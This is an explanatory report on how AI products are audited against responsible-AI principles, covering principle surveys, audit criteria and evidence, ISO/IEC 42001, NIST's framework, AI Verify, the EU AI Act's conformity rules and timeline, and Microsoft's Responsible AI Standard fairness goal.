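# Auditing AI products against responsible-AI principles

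## What a principle-based standard is and what an audit needs

An AI audit checks an AI product, or the organisation behind it, against criteria fixed beforehand. Many of those criteria now come from principle-based standards for responsible AI. Such a standard starts from a short list of broad values, such as fairness, reliability, privacy, transparency and accountability, and derives from them what a team, an organisation or a product must do. An auditor cannot check a value on its own. "The product should be fair", for example, leaves open whom to compare with whom, and how large a difference is too large. Much of the work in an audit is turning values into criteria an auditor can check, and much of the disagreement about such audits is over whether anyone can do this well.

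### How the principles multiplied

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents setting out AI principles, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18; African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. Eleven values recurred, though none appeared in every document. Five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

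Two later surveys found much the same principles. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) grouped 47 principles from 36 documents into eight themes. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) found at least 17 recurring principles in 200 documents from 37 countries. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) counted more than 600 documents, using a looser definition that also includes policy recommendations and strategy reports.

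The guidelines agree largely on words and differ on what those words require. Jobin and colleagues found that calls for transparency differed on what a developer should disclose. Some specified source code, others the limits of the system or the investments behind it. On privacy, Corrêa and colleagues cite Fjeld's team, who contrasted two national papers. The Chinese paper treated gathering data beyond people's consent as compatible with privacy, while the Indian paper called for teaching the public enough to give real consent. Few early guidelines included plans for checking compliance. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared about twenty prominent guidelines, of which 17 covered privacy, 17 covered fairness, and four mentioned certification for AI products.

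The list with the widest official backing is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls it the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024, partly in response to generative AI. The revised principles also address uses outside a system's intended purpose and call for mechanisms that let people override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, now endorse the principles, which are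 a political commitment and not legally binding.

Responsible-AI principles are general partly by design. The OECD wanted a text flexible enough to outlast particular technologies. In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) defend that choice on the grounds that the EU drafted its AI Act before generative AI became prominent, and detailed rules from that period may fit newer systems poorly. They recommend combining broad aims with detailed requirements for risks that people already understand. Some documents are more detailed, including Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Even with these, an auditor must usually work out some of the specifics for a particular product.

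### From principle to finding

Suppose a retailer puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about returns and refunds, and its managers want it to be reliable. Five steps connect that goal to a statement an auditor can sign.

| Link | What it is | The retailer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A broad value, with no account of how to meet it | The chatbot should be reliable |
| Requirement | What a team, organisation or product must do or be | The chatbot must describe the returns policy correctly in normal use |
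| Audit criterion | A requirement specific enough for evidence to settle | On 500 questions drawn at random from last quarter's customer messages about returns, no more than 2% of answers contradict the written policy |
| Evidence | Verifiable information that bears on the criterion | The questions and answers, the product version, the date, and the marks that two reviewers gave each answer |
| Finding | The auditor's recorded conclusion on one criterion, with the evidence for it | Not met: 19 of 500 answers (3.8%) contradicted the policy |

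Each step down the table involves a choice that the principle does not settle. The requirement leaves out delivery times, which customers may care about as much. A random sample of customer messages will include few attempts to trick the chatbot into promising a refund, although the OECD also wants systems to work under "foreseeable use or misuse". The pass mark of 2% wrong answers is a judgement too. At 10,000 questions a month it permits 200 wrong answers, which may be tolerable if each one wastes five minutes of a customer's time but not if it loses them the price of a sofa. If the auditor records these choices, a reader can dispute the pass mark without rerunning the test.

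*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines audit criteria as the set of requirements with which the auditor compares the evidence. That works in an ordinary audit of, say, a contract to deliver 500 bolts by Friday, because the requirement can be checked as written. Requirements derived from AI principles seldom can be, so it helps to keep them separate from the audit criteria.

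### What makes a check an audit

ISO defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it objectively, to determine how far the auditee fulfils the criteria. Its guidelines are for audits of management systems, which are the policies and processes an organisation uses to run its work. ISO allows their use for other audits if the planners give special consideration to the competence needed. For an AI product, the audit team needs someone who knows how to test AI products.

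The parties have to agree on the criteria before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a supplier whose chatbot gets 3.8% of answers wrong has an incentive to argue for a 4% limit. The parties can agree to criteria that the auditee did not choose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, argues that auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating the company's own selection. ISO aims for auditors working separately to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, so a criterion needs rewriting if two competent people could apply it and reach opposite conclusions.

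Audit evidence has to be verifiable and sufficient. A supplier that says it tested the chatbot should provide a dated log that the auditor can rerun, because its assurance alone is only a claim. Auditors have limited time, so they work from samples, and the sample size limits what they can conclude. If the chatbot makes 19 errors in 500 answers, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is about 2.4% to 5.9%, which is entirely above the pass mark. With 12 errors, the interval is about 1.4% to 4.1%, so the true rate could be on either side of the pass mark, but the criterion as worded would still fail the product.

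The evidence must also concern the whole product. A product includes a model, which is the trained program that generates the output, along with instructions, stored documents, an interface and the people who act on the result. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model. Some still presented a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system, including in an audit of software for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer. The retailer's chatbot could run on an excellent model and still quote last year's returns policy if nobody has replaced the file.

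Independence is harder to achieve. ISO says auditors should be independent of the activity they audit wherever practicable, but accepts that small organisations may not fully manage it. In the review by Davis and colleagues, developers of the audited system took part in 46.6% of the audits. Fewer than half of the documents used the word "auditor", and most of those that did left out the auditor's position and qualifications. Developers often have to help because they know where the data and logs are, but someone else should reach the finding.

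Finally, an audit needs a stated conclusion that considers the separate findings together against what the audit set out to establish. The conclusion should specify its scope, the product version and the date, because AI products change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A bare claim that someone has audited a system is worth little. Mökander (2023) argues in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that without a shared understanding of what such an audit involves, outsiders can hardly verify the claim, and it may do harm by giving them a false sense of security.

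### Evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

People often mistake three other activities for audits. The most common is model evaluation, which measures what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance by scoring its answers to a fixed set of questions. An evaluation can end with a number, and it becomes material for an audit once someone compares that number with a criterion. Much of the work called auditing may stop before that comparison. Of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% described audits that produce quantitative metrics, and only 34.5% described a pass-or-fail result or another discrete verdict.

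An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a system may affect and how. The team writes it before release and updates it while the product is in use. For the chatbot, it might record that customers who write poor English are likely to get worse answers. Because the assessment is meant to identify what could go wrong, it is a good source of audit criteria. An auditor can also check whether the team did the study and acted on it.

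Certification is a formal statement by a third party that something meets a named standard. *What is certification?* (2021), published by IAF, the former international forum of accreditation bodies, lists products, processes, systems and persons as things that can be certified. According to the international vocabulary reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, such a statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. A supplier who issues one about its own product is making a declaration, not certifying the product. An audit commonly comes before a certificate, but many audits don't lead to one. A buyer should check what a certificate covers, because one that covers how a company manages AI contains no information about the error rate of that company's chatbot.

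### Who carries out the audit

Auditors classify audits by whose interest the audit serves. Suppose a software firm built the retailer's chatbot. If the firm audits its own product or hires consultants to do so, the audit is first-party. If the retailer, as the customer, audits the chatbot or pays someone else to, the audit is second-party. A third-party audit comes from an independent body, such as a certification company or a regulator. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) also counts researchers and civil-society groups as external auditors.

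Internal auditors have access that external auditors often lack, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. An internal team can find a fault before the product is released, whereas an external audit after release may come too late to prevent harm. Brundage and colleagues observe that third parties free of conflicts of interest often cannot see enough to judge the risk, and they want auditors to have secure access to non-public information. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, because depending on the auditee for fees makes a third party less independent.

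### Process criteria and outcome criteria

A process criterion covers what a team does or documents, such as "the team completed an impact assessment before release, and a named manager signed it." An outcome criterion covers how the product behaves or affects people, such as the 2% limit on wrong answers. The OECD principles provide a basis for both. The robustness principle describes how a system should function, which leads to outcome criteria. The accountability principle calls for traceable datasets and decisions and for risk management at every phase, which leads mostly to process criteria.

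A product can meet every process criterion and still behave badly. Suppose the retailer's standard requires the team to assess impacts, test before release, record the results, appoint a responsible manager and review complaints each quarter. The team could follow every rule, find that 3.8% of the chatbot's answers in the test are wrong, and still have the manager approve its release, because the standard sets no limit on errors. Or the team could test the chatbot on clearly phrased, correctly spelled questions written by its own staff. A high score on that test would be weak evidence of how well the chatbot answers real customers.

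Outcome criteria alone would not be enough either. They cover only what somebody thought to measure on the day of the test. If the chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer once in 10,000 questions, a test of 500 questions will miss it about 95% of the time. For faults that rare, people depend on processes: a log of complaints, someone who reads it, and a way to switch the product off.

Critics raise three main objections to principle-based standards. The first is that the standards are vague, since people who all endorse fairness may mean different things by it. The second is that they are unenforceable. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* quotes Hagendorff's view that AI ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims". The third is that they may not change outcomes, because a company could adopt a standard, and even pass an audit against it, without improving how its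 products affect people.

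## Choosing a standard to audit against

The choice of standard limits what an auditor can conclude, because some standards apply to organisations and others to products. Two of the three objections to principle-based standards, that they are vague and that they are unenforceable, also affect this choice. These objections apply to some standards much more than others.

An auditor is likely to meet six public standards. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework. Experts advising the European Commission wrote the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. Singapore's government developed AI Verify, which combines a checklist with testing software. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, runs the CertifAIEd certification programme. These five are voluntary, but the sixth, the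 EU's AI Act, is a law.

| Standard | What the auditor examines | Type of criteria | Who checks | What a good result lets a company say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Process | A certification body, after the organisation has audited itself | "We hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for this scope" |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation handles AI risks | Mostly process | Anyone, since NIST certifies nobody | "We use the framework" |
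| Assessment List for Trustworthy AI | One AI system | Mostly process, put as questions | The team that builds or uses the system | "We completed the self-assessment" |
| AI Verify | One AI system | Process checks, plus measurements of the model | The company, or a tester it hires | "We ran these tests and got these results" |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | One AI product or service | Mostly process | An assessor authorised by the IEEE, then a certifier | "This product holds a certificate for these criteria" |
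| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One AI system and its provider's quality management | Both, with hardly any numbers | The provider for most uses, an outside body for some | "This system conforms to the Act" |

None of the six sets a maximum error rate for a retailer's chatbot, so somebody still has to write that criterion.

### ISO/IEC 42001

In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, published the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* notes that the standard's ten clauses follow much the same structure as ISO's information-security standard. A company already certified to the information-security standard can reuse many of its existing procedures.

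The first three clauses deal with scope, references and terms, and the other seven contain the requirements. Under clause 4, the software firm that built the retailer's chatbot decides which of its products and activities the management system covers. Under clause 5, its senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Under clause 6, the firm plans how to assess and treat risks and how to study the impact of its systems on people. Clause 7 covers staff, training and records, and under clause 8 the firm carries out its plans. iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, a bookseller's summary of the standard, describes clause 9 as monitoring, measurement, internal audit and management review, and clause 10 as corrective action and continual improvement. A firm with a certificate should therefore have internal audit reports, and a customer can ask to see them.

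Annex A adds a list of controls, which are specific measures against risks. Mohandas, in a guide for the association Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 controls under nine objectives. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, an unsigned reference page, lists the nine areas the controls cover: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties. Annex B gives guidance on putting the controls into practice. According to Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?*, a company may adopt, modify or ignore that guidance.

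The controls are not all mandatory. The firm uses its risk assessment to decide which controls it needs, checks its choice against Annex A in case it has missed any, and writes a statement of applicability that gives a reason for including or excluding each control. The chatbot firm could reasonably exclude a control on acquiring training data because it buys a finished model from another company and trains nothing itself. It would struggle to justify excluding the controls on suppliers, because a supplier provides the most important part of its product.

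A weak management system is easiest to spot in its statement of applicability. In SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, the company's product chief reports regularly seeing a strong AI policy alongside a statement that marks half of Annex A "not applicable" with no evidence. SureCloud sells compliance software, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, and it doesn't say how many it has seen. Still, an auditor can check for them with little effort by reading the reason for each exclusion and looking for a fact about the business that contradicts it.

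### Who certifies, and under what rules

An older standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the general rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, justifies specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff on the grounds that the market is new. An auditor who has spent ten years checking factories' quality procedures may not recognise a sensible test of a language model.

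ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets rules on conflicts of interest, auditors' technical knowledge, the use of outside experts, remote audits, complaints, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. Fourteen of its roughly 30 pages set out or illustrate how to calculate the time an audit should take. Audit time deserves that much attention because certifiers compete for the clients who pay them, and the simplest way to lower the price is to spend fewer days on the audit. The final annex is a template for the certificate. A customer who wants to hold a certifier to these rules has to buy the standard, which ISO sells for 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025).

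A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year. The certifier first reviews the company's documents and then checks whether the company does what they describe. Because unaccredited firms can also issue certificates, a buyer should look for accreditation, which means that a national accreditation body has checked the certifier.

### Reading a certificate

In November 2024 Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the certifier Schellman. The announcement named four services. Amazon Bedrock lets customers build applications on models from several developers, Amazon Q Business is an assistant for office work, Amazon Textract reads text from scanned documents, and Amazon Transcribe turns speech into text.

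Amazon also sold Rekognition, a service that analyses images and faces, but the announced scope did not include it. A customer who read only "AWS is ISO 42001 certified" might have assumed that it did. Scopes change at later audits, so a buyer should look for the exact name of the service on the current certificate. Schellman issued the original certificate eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared, so the first audit took place without its AI-specific rules for certifiers.

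If the retailer's supplier builds the chatbot on Bedrock, the certificate covers how Amazon manages Bedrock. It doesn't cover the supplier, the instructions the supplier wrote for the model or the file containing the returns policy.

The certificate gives no error rates, even for the services it names, because the standard lets each company set its own pass marks. One of the Annex A controls requires an organisation to document how it tests its AI systems and by what criteria. If the chatbot firm sets a pass mark of 10% wrong answers, explains why and tests every release against it, an auditor may well find that the control is in place. But the retailer, which wants no more than 2%, would still have a bad chatbot. A certificate is useful evidence that a supplier has people and procedures for finding and fixing faults, though it does not show whether certified companies make better products.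 Some large customers, including Microsoft, accept it from suppliers.

### Frameworks without a pass or fail

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups the work into four functions: govern (setting policies and responsibilities), map (working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), measure (testing for those harms) and manage (deciding what to do about them). Across these functions, the framework lists 72 outcomes that an organisation should achieve.

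An auditor cannot fail anyone against most of the statements in NIST's framework as they are written. For example, one states that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. A lender could satisfy it by measuring a 20-point gap between the approval rates of two groups and recording it. NIST deliberately let each organisation set its own acceptable level of risk, since a hospital and a maker of video games should not tolerate the same errors. As a result, two companies can both truthfully say that they use the framework while holding their products to very different standards.

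NIST's framework is too vague to use directly as a set of audit criteria, which NIST never intended it to be, but it works well as a source of requirements. Another of its statements is that the organisation shows a system to be valid and reliable before deployment and documents the conditions outside which the results may not hold. An auditor can turn that into two criteria for the chatbot: a maximum error rate on real customer questions, and a written list of the languages and topics that the test left out.

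The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI has similar limits. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published it in 2020 as a companion to its ethics guidelines. A team answers questions about its own system under seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Many questions are about whether the team has a procedure, such as one for avoiding unfair bias. The team assesses its own answers, with no certifier or pass mark. The list is useful before an audit because discussing the questions may reveal that nobody has considered customers who use a screen reader. An auditor who receives a completed list should ask for the document or test behind each "yes".

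Singapore's AI Verify also includes software that tests a model. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it in 2022 and released the code publicly in 2023. A company answers process checks and points to its evidence for each of the framework's 11 principles, and it can also run technical tests for fairness, robustness and explainability. The original toolkit handles models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, such as one that approves loans. A separate toolkit, Moonshot, tests applications built on language models, so it suits the retailer's chatbot better.

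A bank testing its loan model with AI Verify would supply the model and a set of past cases with known outcomes, name the characteristics to compare, such as sex or age, and pick a fairness measure with the help of a decision tree. The software would then calculate the measure for each group and report the results. These results are evidence of how the product behaves, and another tester with the same model, data and settings can reproduce them. But AI Verify does not set an ethical standard, and its developers do not promise that a tested system is free of bias. The bank, or preferably its auditor, must decide before the test how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

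### Certifying a product

IEEE CertifAIEd certifies individual products and services, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not. Its four sets of criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The applicant first describes the product and its risks, which determines which criteria apply. An assessor trained and authorised by the IEEE examines the evidence, and a certifier then decides whether to award the certification mark.

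A product-level certificate is attractive to buyers because it names the product they want to use, but it needs careful reading. A certificate for privacy does not cover bias. Much of the evidence consists of documents about how the developer designed and governs the product, so the certificate can rest largely on process criteria. The IEEE also certifies individual professionals under the same name, so a supplier may employ a certified professional without having any certified products.

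The scheme is also much less widely known than ISO/IEC 42001, and developers have less reason to pay for a mark that customers do not recognise. That could change if buyers began to ask for product certificates in their tenders.

### How the EU AI Act turns values into requirements

The AI Act covers much the same values as the voluntary lists and attaches legal duties to them. How strict these duties are depends on how a system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. A third level requires transparency, and most systems fall into the lowest level, with minimal or no risk.

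The retailer's chatbot belongs to the third level. Its provider must make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The Act sets no limit on wrong answers about refunds. If the provider also sells a tool that ranks job applicants, that tool is high-risk and must meet many requirements.

Articles 8 to 15 contain the requirements for the product. Fairness is covered mainly by Article 10, on data. The provider must use relevant and sufficiently representative data and look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 15 covers reliability and requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For transparency, the provider must give customers usable instructions that include the system's limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stop it. For accountability, the provider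 needs technical documentation, automatic logs and, under Article 17, a quality management system. Privacy is still covered mainly by the EU's data-protection law.

These requirements are more specific than a principle but less specific than an audit criterion. "Appropriate" accuracy for a tool that ranks job applicants could mean many things. However, Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and thresholds it defined in advance, and Article 15 requires it to declare the accuracy levels in the instructions. An auditor can check the product against these figures and can also ask whether they are strict enough, though that is harder to settle.

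The Act allows a provider, under certain conditions, to avoid these duties by arguing that its system poses no significant risk even though the system's use is on the high-risk list. The provider must document its reasoning before it sells the system and register the system in an EU database. An auditor can reasonably start with this document, because whether the duties apply depends on whether its argument is sound.

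### Conformity assessment and self-assessment

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods in Europe.

For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation and confirms that the design process matches that documentation. Auditors call this a first-party audit. The CE mark on such a product means that the provider vouches for it, though buyers may assume it means more.

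Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the exception among the listed uses. A provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission adopts in their place. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an assessment company designated by a member state. A notified body may assess only the types of AI it is designated for. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, introduced codes for these types, with separate ones for generative AI and for systems that process images and video. A provider can use the codes to check that a notified body is qualified to assess its product.

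AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure in those laws. Some of these laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards. If the product contains AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system.

The case for self-assessment is mostly practical. Providers know their systems best, and there may not be enough qualified assessors for every recruitment tool in Europe. The weakness, which all first-party audits share, is that the provider can have a strong reason to find that its product conforms, such as a launch date it has already announced. An authority can later inspect the file and reach a different conclusion, but by then employers may have used the tool to reject thousands of applicants.

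### The standards behind the law

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. According to a Commission reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission asks recognised European standards bodies to write a standard, reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider that follows the standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A provider can choose another route, but then it has to prove compliance without that presumption.

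Most of these standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for them in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard they produced, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, they adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The rest were still in development that month.

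CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. So the first harmonised standard under the Act is about the organisation, much like ISO/IEC 42001. It helps a provider with Article 17, but harmonised standards for the product's accuracy, data and human oversight are still to come. Unless these are ready in time, a provider of facial recognition will be unable to assess itself under the Act and will need a notified body.

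A supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC have adopted that standard too, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists a 2026 European edition. But a European standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal for that purpose, and the Parliament's briefing names only the quality-management standard as harmonised.

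The people who write these standards will settle questions that legislators left open, such as how to measure accuracy or bias. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission for more openness in this work. A technical committee can address the vagueness objection by making a requirement precise enough to audit, but outsiders who cannot follow its discussions will struggle to judge whether it picked a demanding measure or a convenient one.

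### Dates and penalties

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the digital omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. This timetable is current as of December 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models |
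| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that create intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

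If a company puts a recruitment tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design, unless it is intended for public authorities. Software changes constantly, so whether the rules apply will often depend on which updates count as significant. Because providers have a reason to call their updates minor, an auditor should check the version history.

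Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the omnibus delayed the Act's high-risk rules without fixing the Act. She thinks the law over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Someone who thinks the Act is too weak could also object to the delay, because the high-risk rules won't help applicants whom a recruitment tool treats unfairly in 2027.

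Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* gives the maximum fines under the EU AI Act as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties, whichever is higher. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* also lists a maximum of €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum in the 3% tier is €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, and the omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms for the two lower tiers. If one of these larger firms had a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine in the 3% tier would be €3 million.

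According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying model. For those systems, it can inspect premises, order access, appoint independent auditors and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate.

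The objection that responsible-AI standards are unenforceable applies to only some of them. Nobody can enforce the NIST framework or the EU's assessment list unless a contract or another law refers to them. A certifier can withdraw an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the company may still sell its product. The AI Act has sanctions, but for high-risk systems they do not start until December 2027. If an auditor finds in early 2027 that a recruitment tool falls short of Article 15, the finding will be useful, but the shortfall will not yet be a breach of that article.

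### Which standard to choose

Whoever commissions the audit should write down the conclusion they need and then look for a standard that can support it. They will often need two standards, one for the organisation and one for the product.

A buyer needs to know whether a product will work for its customers or staff. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a reasonable way to narrow a list of suppliers if the scope names the right service and the buyer has read the statement of applicability. The buyer should then set its own outcome criteria and test the product on its own cases. The retailer, for example, would put the 2% limit and the test method in the contract. For a high-risk product, the buyer should also ask how the supplier plans to meet the AI Act, and from December 2027 it should ask for the declaration of conformity and find out who did the assessment.

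A developer's first consideration is the law in the places where it sells. If its product is high-risk in the EU, the best choice is to audit against Articles 8 to 15 now and use EN 18286 for quality management, because changing a product's data or logging is cheaper before release than after. If customers keep asking for a certificate, ISO/IEC 42001 is the one they are most likely to recognise. A small developer with a low-risk product may need none of these. It can use the NIST framework to look for risks it has missed, turn the important ones into criteria and test the product against them with AI Verify or similar software.

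A public body has greater responsibility because the people affected by its decisions, such as applicants for housing benefit, usually cannot go elsewhere. It should start with the law. From December 2027, this will include a duty for public bodies using most listed high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The EU's assessment list can help the body decide what to ask. For the audit, it should choose criteria for the product and pay someone other than the supplier to check the product against them, even where the Act lets the supplier assess itself. It also has to secure the auditor's access to the system, its logs and its test data before signing the contract, since the supplier has little reason to grant that access afterwards.

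## How Microsoft turns its principles into requirements and evidence

Public standards leave a company to decide what its own engineers must do. Microsoft fills in much of this detail in two published sets of rules, the Responsible AI Standard for its product teams and the Data Protection Requirements for its suppliers. The supplier rules look more like audit criteria because each one lists the evidence a supplier must be able to produce.

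### The 2022 standard

Microsoft wrote its first Responsible AI Standard in 2019. It concluded that the standard was vague, according to *Ethical AI 2.0*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A group of more than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers, engineers and other specialists then wrote version 2, as Microsoft explains in a guide to the standard. Microsoft published this version in June 2022, after removing internal links, references and examples (Microsoft, 2022).

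Version 2 starts from six principles: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. It divides each principle into more concrete goals (Microsoft, 2022). Accountability, for example, has five goals, including impact assessment, data governance and human oversight. The six principles have 17 goals in total, and the goals have 87 numbered requirements, each a step that a team must take. Many goals also come with recommended tools, such as Fairlearn, a free software package for comparing how well a model works for different groups of people.

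Each goal begins by stating which systems it covers. Nine of the 17 cover every AI system. Goal F2, on the allocation of resources and opportunities, covers only systems that directly affect who gets them in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. If Microsoft had built the retailer's chatbot, its team could reasonably leave out F2, but a team building a tool to rank job applicants could not. An auditor should check these decisions early, because a team that wrongly rules out a goal skips every requirement under it.

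Many requirements carry a tag that shows an auditor where to look for evidence. "Impact Assessment" means the team records its answer in a standard form, which Microsoft (2022) has published. "Transparency Note" refers to a document for customers, which Microsoft requires for platform services it offers externally. "Ongoing Evaluation Checkpoint" marks work that the team must repeat after release, so the evidence must include results from after launch.

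### One goal from start to finish

Under Goal F1, which covers quality of service, a product should work about as well for one demographic group as for another. Suppose a Microsoft team is building a telephone version of the retailer's chatbot, which has to turn callers' speech into text before answering. The team suspects the chatbot will make more mistakes with older callers. The middle column of the table summarises what F1 requires, and the last column gives invented examples of the evidence.

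| Requirement | What the team must do | What an auditor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| F1.1 | Identify the groups most at risk of worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors | A list that includes callers over 70, and women over 70 with a regional accent |
| F1.2 | Check whether the data include these groups, and collect more where they don't | The number of recordings from each group, before and after |
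| F1.3 | Define the test: the parts of the system, the measures and the data | A test plan with a date |
| F1.4 | Set the pass marks | "No group has more than 8% of its words transcribed wrongly, and no two groups differ by more than 3 points" |
| F1.5 | Test the system against them | 9% of words wrong for callers over 70, and 5% for everyone else |
| F1.6 | Reassess the design to help groups that fall short and to narrow the gaps | A record of the changes, and a second test with 8.5% and 5% |
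| F1.7 | Document any "justifiable factors" that account for what remains | An analysis of the recordings with the most errors |
| F1.8 | Document the results and decide how often to repeat the test | The results and a schedule |
| F1.9 | Tell customers which groups may get worse service, by how much and why | The published document |

These steps largely answer the objection that fairness is too vague to audit, because a team that follows them has to decide whom to compare, on what measure, and how large a difference is too large. But the team makes all these decisions itself. Like NIST's framework, the standard leaves the acceptable level of risk to its users, so one team could allow a gap of 3 points and another a gap of 10. An auditor who only checks whether a team met its own limit may learn very little. The auditor should also ask why the team chose that limit, and whether it did so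 before or after seeing the results.

F1.4 also seems to make a minimum level of performance optional. It requires a team to set a maximum difference between groups, but refers to "any" minimum level. Without a minimum, a service that got 20% of words wrong for every group could pass, because there would be no difference between groups. To catch that problem, an auditor would have to use goal RS1, which requires an acceptable error rate for the system as a whole.

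The later steps deal with a product that misses its pass marks. Under F1.6 the team has to reconsider the design, including its training data and algorithm. Microsoft concedes that it is "seldom clear" how to trade one group's results against overall performance, and tells teams to consult their attorney about this. F1.6 does not require the team to keep working until the product reaches the target. In the example, the product still gets 8.5% of words wrong for callers over 70, and the gap is still 3.5 points.

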